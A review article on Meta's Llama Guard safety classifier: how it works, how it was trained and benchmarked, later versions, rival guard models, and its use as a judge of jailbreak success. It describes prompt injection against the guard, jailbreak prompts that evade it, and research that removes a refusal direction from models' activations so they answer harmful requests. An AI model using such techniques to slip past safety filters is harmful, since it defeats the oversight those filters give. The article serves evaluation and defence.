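# Llama Guard's influence as a safety classifier and as a judge of harmful outputs in research

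## How Llama Guard classifies prompts and responses

Llama Guard is a language model that labels the prompts a person sends to a chatbot, or the chatbot's responses, as "safe" or "unsafe". Models that do this for another AI system are called guard models. They check each text against a policy, a written list of harm categories with descriptions. Meta released Llama Guard as a free download in December 2023. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) describes the licensing as permissive for research and commercial use.

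Developers can use a guard model to catch harmful requests before they reach a chatbot, or harmful answers before they reach the user. Most chatbots are also trained to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around that training, can make them comply. Guard models make mistakes too. They can annoy legitimate users by labeling harmless text harmful (a false positive) or let harmful text through by labeling it harmless (a false negative).

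Hakan Inan and ten colleagues at Meta wanted a filter of this kind for chatbots. The obvious candidates in 2023 were Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which websites already used to screen comments and posts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes them on four grounds.

The services did not separate the user's role from the AI's. Users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly provide them, so a question and its answer can carry quite different risks. Each service also enforced a fixed policy, and OpenAI's design shows why that is hard to change. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a "lightweight" model with eight separate output units, one for each category of content. It has no unit for illegal weapons, and adding one would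 require collecting labelled examples and training again. The third complaint was that developers could only send text to a company's server and get scores back, and could not retrain the model on their own data. Finally, the models were small and less capable than the large language models of the day.

Meta's solution was to take a large language model and write the policy into its prompt.

### One classification, step by step

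Llama Guard's input is a single block of text with four parts. The first is an instruction to check for unsafe content in either the "User" messages or the "Agent" (chatbot) messages. The second is the policy, written as a numbered list of categories, the third is the conversation, and the fourth describes the required output. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if "unsafe", list the violated categories on a second line. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the exact wording, and its entry for Llama Guard 4, a later version, has nearly the same template.

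The original policy has six categories:

- O1, Violence and Hate
- O2, Sexual Content
- O3, Criminal Planning
- O4, Guns and Illegal Weapons
- O5, Regulated or Controlled Substances
- O6, Self-Harm

Each category has a list of what "should not" appear in a text and a list of what "can". Under Criminal Planning, for example, a text should not help people plan theft, kidnapping or financial crimes. It can explain how crimes happen, as long as it is not detailed enough to serve as a roadmap for committing one. Self-Harm also has a "should" list, under which a reply to someone who expresses a wish to hurt themselves should point them to health resources. Inan and colleagues consider a reply that doesn't do this inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". This requirement is meant for the chatbot and would make little sense applied to the user.

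Llama Guard uses the same model to classify prompts and responses, and the developer changes the wording of the task to switch between them. In one worked example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. To classify the prompt, the developer sends Llama Guard the instruction for "User" messages and the question, which must be sent without the chatbot's answer. The output is "safe" because asking how to buy an exotic animal breaks none of the listed rules. To classify the response, the developer changes the instruction to "Agent" and includes both the question and the answer. The output is then "unsafe", with O3 on the second line, because the answer encourages theft.

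A bare verdict is often too crude, since some developers would rather block too much and others too little. Llama Guard can supply a score as well. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before it writes one it computes a raw score, $z$, for every token it could choose. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the whole decision sits in the first token of the output. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual conversion into a probability, which ignores all other tokens:

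$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If the raw score for "unsafe" is two points higher than the one for "safe", the result is 0.88, and if it is five points higher, the result is 0.99. The developer picks a threshold, and anything above it counts as unsafe. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives and more false positives.

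Llama Guard's confidence can differ widely from its accuracy, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the text is harmful. Liu and colleagues grouped the predictions of nine guard models by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with how often its verdicts were right. For the original Llama Guard, the average gap was 28.5 percentage points on prompts and 22.7 on responses. On one large set of prompts, most of its predictions had a confidence above 90%. The score is useful for ranking texts, but developers need to test on labelled examples to choose a sensible threshold.

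To get a score for an individual category, the developer lists only that category in the prompt. The tiger answer should be classified as "unsafe" when only Criminal Planning is listed and "safe" when only Sexual Content is listed. Running the model once for each of the six categories gives six scores. This works only if the model bases its classification on the listed categories, which Meta had to train it to do.

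### Training

Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard from Llama 2 7B, the smallest of three sizes of Meta's general-purpose language model, with about seven billion parameters. They chose this size mainly because it is cheap to run.

The prompts came from the AI company Anthropic, which had paid people to attack its chatbots in conversation and published the results. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports about 40,000 attacks. Inan and colleagues kept only the first human message of each conversation they used. An internal Llama model then wrote new responses, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team, the staff whose job is to attack its models, labelled every prompt and response as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category.

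This produced 13,997 labelled prompt-response pairs. Roughly half of the prompts (7,228) and half of the responses (6,550) were safe. The unsafe prompts were spread unevenly across categories, with 3,915 in Criminal Planning, 166 in Guns and Illegal Weapons and 89 in Self-Harm.

A random 3:1 split set aside a quarter of the pairs for testing. Training on the remainder took 500 steps, about one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight graphics processors. By the standards of language models this is tiny. (The model card from Meta describes the data a little differently, with about 13,000 training examples and some extra prompts from in-house attacks.)

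If every training example had listed the same six categories in the same order, the model could have memorised them and ignored the list. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues altered the examples. In some, they dropped a random number of categories that the text did not violate and kept the label unchanged. In others, they dropped every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". In the tiger conversation, for example, advice to rob a zoo becomes "safe" if Criminal Planning is removed, because the advice violates none of the remaining categories. They also shuffled the numbering, so that O3 did not always mean Criminal Planning. *LPG* (2026), which trains a much newer guard model, also drops the violated categories and changes the label to "safe" in 30% of its unsafe examples.

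These changes train a model to ignore categories missing from the list, but they don't expose it to any category outside the original six.

### The results in 2023

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with the existing services by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. AUPRC summarizes both across all thresholds as a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

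| | Meta's test set, prompts | Meta's test set, responses | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

In the first two columns, Llama Guard leads by a wide margin on a test that favoured it. The test pairs came from the same pool as its training pairs, and the same red team labelled both under the same policy. The rival services had not been trained on that policy and did not cover parts of it. On prompts about guns and illegal weapons, OpenAI's service scored 0.035 against Llama Guard's 0.798, mostly because OpenAI's service had no such category. A year earlier, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI had found it "not surprising" that their own model did best on data labelled with their own categories. Meta acknowledges in its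 model card that the comparisons are "not exactly apples-to-apples".

At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard caught 86.4% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's own test set, and 12% of the prompts it flagged were safe. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had no special training for the task, only a prompt. It caught 94.7% of the unsafe prompts, but 28% of the prompts it flagged were safe.

The other two columns are a fairer test. OpenAI's set contains 1,680 examples labeled under OpenAI's policy, which favored OpenAI's service, but Llama Guard scored within 0.01 of it. ToxicChat came from none of the developers whose tools were compared. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it from 10,166 real messages that users had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and Llama Guard scored highest on it.

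Llama Guard's AUPRC of 0.626 on ToxicChat is not directly comparable to its 0.945 on Meta's test set, because only 7.1% of ToxicChat messages are toxic, while about half of Meta's test items are unsafe. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 0.07 on ToxicChat and about 0.5 on Meta's test set. Harmful messages are also rare in most real traffic, so ToxicChat is probably the better guide to how the model would have performed in use.

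### Supplying a new policy by prompt

Inan and colleagues claimed that a developer could give Llama Guard a different policy just by editing the prompt, and they tested this on OpenAI's moderation set. Llama Guard scored 0.837 without any adaptation and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions in the prompt. Adding two to four examples for each category raised the score to 0.872, above the 0.856 for OpenAI's own service.

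The gains are small, 0.010 from the new policy and another 0.025 from the examples, and each is a single figure with no margin of error. More importantly, Llama Guard was already within 0.02 of OpenAI's service before it was given OpenAI's policy, presumably because the two policies overlap heavily. Both cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. A test like this therefore can't show much about how the model would handle a policy unlike anything in its training.

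Later evidence on that point is discouraging. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, a user named celmore25 described giving Llama Guard 2 a rule against engaging with competitors of the bank JP Morgan. The test conversation asked about Goldman Sachs, and the model classified it as "safe". A member of Meta's Llama team replied that the "unsafe" score was 0.020. It rose to 0.148 when the policy named Goldman Sachs as a competitor, and to 0.202 when a note after the conversation nearly stated the answer. The team member acknowledged that generalisation "could still be limited" for categories far from ordinary content moderation, and linked to a similar complaint about the original Llama Guard.

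Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, ran a larger test, with 543 conversations and custom rules that went well beyond the usual safety topics. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, averaged 72.1% on six ordinary safety datasets but was 13.1% on the custom rules. Part of the drop may come from the format, since the researchers had to put all the rules into one category called "Policy Violations". A model of similar size that they trained on such rules scored 73.1%.

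Applying a written policy is still hard for systems much stronger than Llama Guard. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to name exactly which rules of a policy a conversation had broken, a stricter test than asking for a safe-or-unsafe verdict. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. This fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts.

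### The limits that Meta stated

Inan and colleagues described several weaknesses in Llama Guard. Its common-sense knowledge is limited to its training data, so it can misjudge texts that depend on facts it never learned. All of its safety training data and most of the data used to train Llama 2 were in English, and they did not guarantee its performance in other languages. They did not claim that the training examples covered every part of the policy. They also warned against using Llama Guard as a chatbot, because it has no safety training for that role and may write unethical or unsafe text.

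Finally, Inan and colleagues warned that prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions inside the text a model is processing, might alter or bypass Llama Guard's intended use. Llama Guard receives its own instructions and the conversation under review as one block of text, so a message could contain instructions for the guard model instead of the chatbot.

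## Later versions, fine-tuned variants and similar models

Meta has released three more generations of Llama Guard, and many other organizations now publish guard models that work in much the same way. Similarity alone is weak evidence of influence, because several teams could have had the same idea. The link is strongest when developers download Llama Guard's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and train them further. Developers can also reuse its training data or prompt format, or state that they followed its example.

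### Meta's own successors

Meta made each later version by training a newer general-purpose Llama model as a classifier, not by building on the original's weights. The later versions keep the name, most of the prompt format and some of the data. Llama Guard 3's training set includes the original's English examples, according to the model card in Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. Llama Guard 4's includes data from Llama Guard 3, according to the card in NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

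| Version | Base model | Parameters | Languages | Images | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (December 2023) | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | English | No | 6 categories of Meta's own |
| Llama Guard 2 (April 2024) | Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | Mainly English | No | 11 categories aligned with MLCommons |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B or Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 8, 1 or 11 billion | 8 | 11B version only | 13 MLCommons categories; the 8B version adds code interpreter abuse |
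| Llama Guard 4 (April 2025) | Llama 4 Scout, cut down | 12 billion | Multilingual; Meta tested 8 | Yes, several at once | The same 14 categories as Llama Guard 3 8B |

Llama Guard 2 scored an F1 of 0.915, compared with 0.665 for the original, according to *Meta Llama Guard 2 8B*, a hosting company's page. Meta changed the safety policy between the two versions, so part of that gap probably comes from testing the old model on categories it wasn't trained on.

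The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 added support for seven languages besides English, as well as checks on chatbots that search the web or run code. On Meta's English test set, its F1 was 0.939, up from 0.877 for Llama Guard 2, and its false positive rate fell from 8.1% to 4.0%. To achieve this, Meta expanded the training data with harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse. The gains in other languages were uneven. F1 rose from 0.681 to 0.873 in Italian but did not change in Spanish, where the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 2.3%.

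Meta later added a 1B version small enough to run on a user's device and an 11B version that can read images. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, Meta's license for the image version gives no rights to individuals living in the European Union or companies based there, though people there can use products that contain the model.

Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a much larger "mixture of experts" model. Many of Scout's layers contain sixteen alternative sub-networks, a router that chooses between them, and one shared sub-network. Meta removed the routers and the sixteen alternatives, then trained the remaining model as a classifier.

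According to its model card, Llama Guard 4 caught between 41% and 69% of the unsafe responses across Meta's tests on text and images. The Llama Guard 3 models caught between 31% and 65% in the same tests, although the Llama Guard 3 card reports 93.1% on English responses. The newer tests weight each harm category equally, so a few weak categories can pull the average down, and the examples may also be harder.

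Meta released Llama Guard 4 alongside Llama Prompt Guard 2, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools*. Despite the similar name, Prompt Guard 2 is a different kind of classifier, with only 86 million parameters and no written policy. It labels prompts as malicious if they look like an attack on the chatbot and benign otherwise.

Meta does not appear to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4, which it still describes as the latest safeguard model and offers for download. It has not released a Llama Guard 5 alongside its newer general-purpose models, which it sells under the name Muse.

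### The MLCommons hazard categories

Since Llama Guard 2, Meta has based the classifier's policy on a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks. The full list has 13: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections.

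Meta adopted a shared list of harm categories because a guard model tends to do best on test data labeled under its own policy, which had made Meta's 2023 results lopsided. This problem would shrink if all developers used the same list.

The new list is broader than the original six categories and divides them differently. Guns and drugs, which each had a category before, became examples under non-violent crimes. Defamation, intellectual property and elections are new, and they are hard to classify because the verdict can depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a claim about a living person is true. Meta acknowledges this in the model cards for Llama Guard 3 and 4, and recommends more complex systems where these categories matter a lot.

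Other developers have not settled on the MLCommons list. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model from the software company ServiceNow, uses a different list with 16 categories. It compares guard models only on safe and unsafe labels because their category lists are incompatible. *Shieldstral* (2026), a report on a guard model from the French company Mistral AI, rejects the goal of a single list, noting that the same text could be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental health platform.

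### Aegis, a model trained from Llama Guard

In 2024, NVIDIA created its Aegis models by further training the original Llama Guard on its own labeled data, under a policy whose 13 risk categories differ from the MLCommons ones. The released models have "LlamaGuard" in their names.

NVIDIA fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard because its labelers could mark a text as "needs caution" when it was neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. NVIDIA trained the Defensive version to treat these texts as unsafe and the Permissive version to treat them as safe.

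NVIDIA had a practical reason to retrain Llama Guard, which fits NVIDIA's safety policy poorly. On NVIDIA's first Aegis test set, *AprielGuard* reports F1 scores of 0.63, 0.70 and 0.64 for Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4. IBM's guard models, which are not based on Llama Guard, scored between 0.85 and 0.88.

The Aegis data has also been used outside this pair of models. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) took about 71% of their guard model's training examples from the second Aegis dataset. Their model contains no Llama Guard weights, so its connection to Llama Guard is indirect at best.

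### Models with a similar design

Most of the well-known alternatives to Llama Guard started from general-purpose models made by companies other than Meta. Google trained ShieldGemma from Gemma 2, Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard from Qwen3, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss. None of these three derives from Llama Guard's weights.

They may still have borrowed the idea, but this is hard to prove because even in 2023 Meta was not alone in giving a language model a written policy and asking for a verdict. GPT-4 did the same job in Inan and colleagues' own tests, and Zhang and colleagues point to ShieldLM as an early guard model that accepts rules written by the user.

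Llama Guard's influence is clearest in how later developers describe the problem. *AprielGuard* cites the Llama Guard paper and criticizes older moderation services on three of the four grounds that Inan and colleagues gave two years earlier. Shieldstral's training also resembles Llama Guard's, because it pairs a harmful text with questions about categories that the text does not violate, for which the right answer is "no". Mistral's team knew of Llama Guard, which their report cites as an earlier guard model, but they could have arrived at this technique independently.

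The alternatives differ from Llama Guard mainly in what they label and whose policy they apply:

- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, labels harmful prompts and harmful responses, and also detects whether the chatbot refused. A developer can use it to find harmless requests that a chatbot wrongly turns down, which a safe-or-unsafe label would not reveal.
- ShieldGemma has a much narrower policy than Llama Guard, with four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment.
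- IBM's Granite Guardian also looks for jailbreak attempts, profanity, and made-up content in systems that retrieve documents or use tools. One version can write out its reasoning before the verdict. This did not help in ServiceNow's tests, where its F1 was 0.87 without reasoning and 0.86 with it.
- PolyGuard covers 17 languages, compared with eight for Llama Guard 3.
- Qwen3Guard covers up to 119 languages and dialects, and Qwen (2025) added risk levels to the usual verdict. Between "safe" and "unsafe" there is a "controversial" label, which developers can count either way.
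- OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy. The developer has to write one, and the model reasons about it before giving a verdict.

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", deals with the same gray area as NVIDIA's two Aegis models, but developers can choose whether to count it as unsafe without switching models. In ServiceNow's tests, counting it as unsafe raised the share of harmful items caught from 87% to 94% but doubled the false positive rate from 9% to 18%.

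### Does changing the policy change the verdict?

The main claim for Llama Guard was that developers could change its verdicts by editing the policy, without retraining the model. Meta says developers can also use Llama Guard 2's prompt template "to create custom categories". Zhang and colleagues nevertheless classify the whole Llama Guard series as guard models with a fixed list of risks.

Developers can write any category into Llama Guard's prompt, but custom categories are not much use if the model mostly fails to apply them. Meta trained the models on a fixed set of categories, and Llama Guard 3 did very badly on the unusual rules that Hoover and colleagues gave it.

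Newer guard models are trained directly for this skill. Shieldstral takes a single yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and computes a score from the "yes" and "no" tokens, much as Llama Guard does from "safe" and "unsafe". To create training data, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that they violated one category but not a closely related one. The training set paired each rewritten text with a question about each category, so the correct answer was "yes" for one and "no" for the other. Shieldstral had about 54 million training samples, thousands of times as many as the original Llama Guard.

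Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3% on a test of this kind. In one example, the model must decide whether texts describe deliberate physical harm, and the correct answer is "no" for some texts about kidnapping. A model that flagged anything unpleasant would therefore fail. Mistral built the test itself, by much the same method as the training data, though with separate categories and different language models. The test also requires the model to answer only one question at a time.

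Real policies have many rules that interact, as do the policies in SafePyramid, the June 2026 benchmark on which even GPT-5.5 struggled. It pairs 1,000 conversations with policies that average 16 rules at the easiest level and 33 at the hardest. Zhang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-safeguard and other guard models that accept custom policies, but not Llama Guard. The table compares two of these guard models with GPT-5.5, again counting only exact matches.

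| Model and setting | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

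gpt-oss-safeguard was passable on separate rules when given the whole policy, but almost useless once rules had exceptions. Most of the loss was recovered when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context for each. So the model can apply a rule, but often fails to identify which of some 29 rules override which others. Splitting up the policy is a workable fix, although it requires running the model once per rule.

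Exact match is a harsh standard, since a typical conversation breaks about six rules and one mistake counts as failure. Even so, the promise holds only for simple rules, and only for models whose developers trained them to follow new ones.

### How Llama Guard compares as a filter

Three recent studies compare Llama Guard with its main rivals. *AprielGuard* pooled 11 safety datasets, Lek and colleagues averaged scores over six, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a new benchmark in English and Chinese. All scores below are F1, out of 100.

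| | *AprielGuard*, prompts and responses | Lek and colleagues, prompts and responses | Wu and colleagues, prompts | Wu and colleagues, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | – | – | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 80 | – | 70.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79 | 78.1 | 73.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 77 | 75.8 | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 65 | 74.6 | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | – | 84.8 | 86.4 | 69.9 |
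| Granite Guardian | 87 (8B) | 82.3 (5B) | – | – |
| PolyGuard 8B | – | – | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89 ("controversial" counts as safe) | 82.8 | 88.4 | 83.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 85 | – | 87.0 | 81.4 |

Llama Guard scores below all of its rivals except ShieldGemma in every column. Llama Guard 4 also scores below Llama Guard 3 in every column, even though Meta reported that it matched or exceeded the older version overall. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that Llama Guard 3 scored higher on text prompts, with 67.7 to Llama Guard 4's 62.8.

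None of these tests is neutral. ServiceNow, Lek's team and Zhu's team were each presenting their own guard models. Wu and colleagues were not, but they took most of their labels from a majority vote of three language models. One of the three was a Qwen model, which could favor Qwen3Guard. The test sets also follow policies other than Meta's. Still, the studies used different data and agree closely on how Llama Guard compares with other models, so its deficit is probably real.

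Llama Guard's strength is its low rate of false alarms. Lek and colleagues tested it and other classifiers on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 94.8% of these as safe and Llama Guard 4 93.2%, compared with 80.2% for Qwen3Guard 8B, 77.0% for WildGuard and only 27.9% for the smallest Granite Guardian. In ServiceNow's tests, the Llama Guard models had false positive rates of 5% to 7%, while most of the stronger models had rates of 9% to 18%.

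A classifier can easily score high on PHTest by flagging very little. The largest ShieldGemma had the best score, 98.0%, but its F1 on the six datasets with both harmful and harmless items was only 35.7. Llama Guard also tends to flag too little, though to a much lesser degree. It missed about 30% of the harmful items in ServiceNow's tests.

A lower threshold would help Llama Guard 3 a lot on some data. On the BeaverTails dataset of chatbot responses, its F1 was only 67.8 at the standard threshold, but its AUPRC was 0.89, not far below the best model's 0.94. No threshold would close the gap with Qwen3Guard 8B on the real user messages in ToxicChat, where Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.58 and Qwen3Guard 8B had 0.90.

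Llama Guard 4 also did poorly on prompts with images, with an average F1 of 38.8 in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Their own 7B model scored 92.4, but it had an advantage because it was trained on data from four of the five image benchmarks.

### Newly written prompts

Another problem with public test sets is that developers may have trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with accuracy on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard 8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, WildGuard from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Llama Guard 3 8B from 51.1% to 24.8%. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 fell less, from 60.9% to 51.0%.

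Some of these drops largely reflect how many harmless prompts each set contained. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were, so a model that rarely flags anything scores much higher on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3% of the harmless prompts in the study. Excluding those prompts, it caught roughly 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, a very small drop. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about 91% and 30%, so its decline is real. It could come from training on the public prompts, or from the new ones being harder, since Young wrote them to get past guard models. The new set is also small, with only 145 prompts.

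Llama Guard 3's low starting point is the bigger concern. Most of Young's harmful public prompts were jailbreaks shared online, and *AprielGuard* found a similar weakness with a larger collection. Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% of the plainly harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, but only 27% of jailbreak prompts gathered from sites such as Reddit and Discord. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 94% of those jailbreak prompts. Some jailbreak prompts contain no harmful request, so Llama Guard's policy gives it no clear reason to flag them. A developer who used Llama Guard 3 to filter only prompts would let most of these jailbreaks through, and would also need to check the chatbot's responses to catch the harm.

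## How researchers use Llama Guard to score jailbreaks and refusals

Meta built Llama Guard to filter chatbot traffic, but researchers also use it to score experiments. A study of a new jailbreak, or of a change that might weaken a model's refusals, can produce thousands of responses, more than most teams can read. Llama Guard is a common choice for sorting them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) found that 10 of 76 papers on attacking language models used Llama Guard, more than used any other classifier.

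### The judging procedure

A study of this kind starts with a fixed set of harmful requests. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, published a set of 100, spread over ten categories such as malware, fraud and disinformation. The researchers put each request to the tested model, often inside a jailbreak prompt, and save the response. A judge then labels each response as harmful or harmless, and the attack success rate is the share labeled harmful:

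$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{responses judged harmful}}{\text{all responses judged}}$$

When researchers use Llama Guard to judge jailbreaks, they have it classify the target model's response rather than the prompt, because they already know the request is harmful. They count each response labeled "unsafe" as a successful attack.

Some studies allow many attempts at each request and count the request as a success if the judge marks any of them as successful. The attack success rate is then the share of requests that succeed, and tends to be higher.

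### Why a downloadable classifier was attractive

Many earlier studies used a list of phrases to detect refusals. A short program counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and as a successful jailbreak otherwise. This method is free and gives the same result every time. However, it doesn't measure whether a response is harmful, so a model that rambles or changes the subject counts as jailbroken.

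Other researchers used GPT-4 to grade the responses, which is more accurate. *JailbreakBench* objects that GPT-4 is expensive to query and that OpenAI can change it. The model can also give different verdicts on the same text, even with a fixed random seed. A study that relies on GPT-4 may therefore be impossible to repeat a year later.

Llama Guard reads the whole response, as GPT-4 does, but it is free and its weights don't change once downloaded. *JailbreakBench* found negligible randomness when running such models locally. Querying them through a hosting company changed attack success rates by at most 1 to 3 percentage points.

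A dedicated classifier also avoids a problem with chat models, which sometimes refuse to judge harmful text. Llama 3 8B often refused even with a prompt written for it. Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained from a model of the same family and size, works as a judge.

### The PAIR study's choice of judge

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced PAIR, which searches for jailbreaks automatically. For the July 2024 version, they compared six possible judges on 100 pairs of prompts and responses based on AdvBench. Three experts labeled each pair, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

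| Judge | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT, a small older language model | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Llama Guard came fourth on agreement, behind even the refusal phrases, and missed nearly half of the jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues still chose it, arguing that a judge should above all avoid calling harmless behavior a jailbreak, even if this lowers the success rate of every attack. They also wanted others to be able to reproduce their experiments, which ruled out the GPT-4 models.

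The paper describes Llama Guard's false positive rate as the lowest, but its table gives a lower rate, 4%, for BERT. This hardly affects the choice of Llama Guard, since BERT missed 74% of the jailbreaks. The percentages fit a test set of 43 jailbreaks and 57 harmless responses, so Llama Guard wrongly flagged four responses, only two more than BERT.

The argument for a cautious judge makes sense when a paper's main claim is that an attack works, because missed jailbreaks make the attack look weaker than it is. The argument is weak when a paper claims that a model or defense is safe, because missed jailbreaks then make the result look better.

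The team used a prompt from *JailbreakBench* that modified Meta's released policy. It kept the six original categories and added a seventh, misinformation, on which Meta had never trained the model. It also instructed Llama Guard to label a response "safe" if it only expressed willingness to help, for example by starting with "Sure", without providing the harmful content.

### Scoring refusal and harm separately

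Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) needed a judge for experiments that altered a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal in each one depends largely on a single direction in those activations. Removing that direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

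*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* gives each response two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the response contains any of 12 phrases, such as "I cannot", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2 labels the response "safe" and 0 if it labels it "unsafe". On the 100 harmful requests from *JailbreakBench*, the unmodified models scored high on both, and removing the direction that mediates refusal lowered both scores.

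The safety score matters because a model can stop saying "I'm sorry" without becoming harmful. Tampering with a model's activations could break it so that it produces gibberish, which also contains no refusal phrases. A drop in the safety score is evidence that the modified model is producing harmful content.

Arditi and colleagues give examples where the scores disagree. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one modified model replied that it is round. Another wrote a "bomb" tutorial based on baking soda and citric acid. Neither response contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard 2 labeled both "safe". In a third case, the model said it could not help with breaking into a chemical or biological facility, then outlined how to do it. This response counted as a refusal under the phrase list, but Llama Guard 2 labeled it "unsafe".

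The safety score can't replace the refusal score, though. A list of yoga's benefits and a refusal to provide one are both safe, so Llama Guard can't detect a model that refuses too much. *JailbreakBench* also needed a separate judge, Llama 3 8B, to look for refusals on 100 harmless requests, and found that Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them.

Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2's default prompt, which lists 11 categories of harm but not misinformation or defamation. Ten of the 100 requests ask for disinformation, and one of the paper's examples is a defamatory article about a US president, so the safety score may count some harmful answers as safe. When comparing their method with other jailbreaks, the team switched to HarmBench's requests and classifier, following that benchmark's standard procedure.

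### Reasoning models and longer conversations

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so a judge has much more text to evaluate. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tested whether existing judges still work on these longer outputs. They gave each of six reasoning models 60 harmful requests, labeled the 360 responses by hand, and discarded 88 they were unsure about, leaving 272.

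Llama Guard agreed with the human labels on 88.2% of these, compared with 80.9% for HarmBench's classifier, 80.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70.2% for a check for refusal phrases. Dropping the unclear cases probably made the test easier for every judge, but Llama Guard's lead is substantial. Jiang and colleagues call the judge "Llama-Guard" and cite Inan and colleagues' 2023 paper, but don't give a version number.

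Researchers in one study used Llama Guard to score 12 reasoning models. It labeled 84.7% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to 310 plainly harmful requests as safe, but only 62.8% of its responses to 250 jailbreak prompts. For the smallest model in the DeepSeek-R1 family, it labeled 19.2% of responses to the plainly harmful requests as safe.

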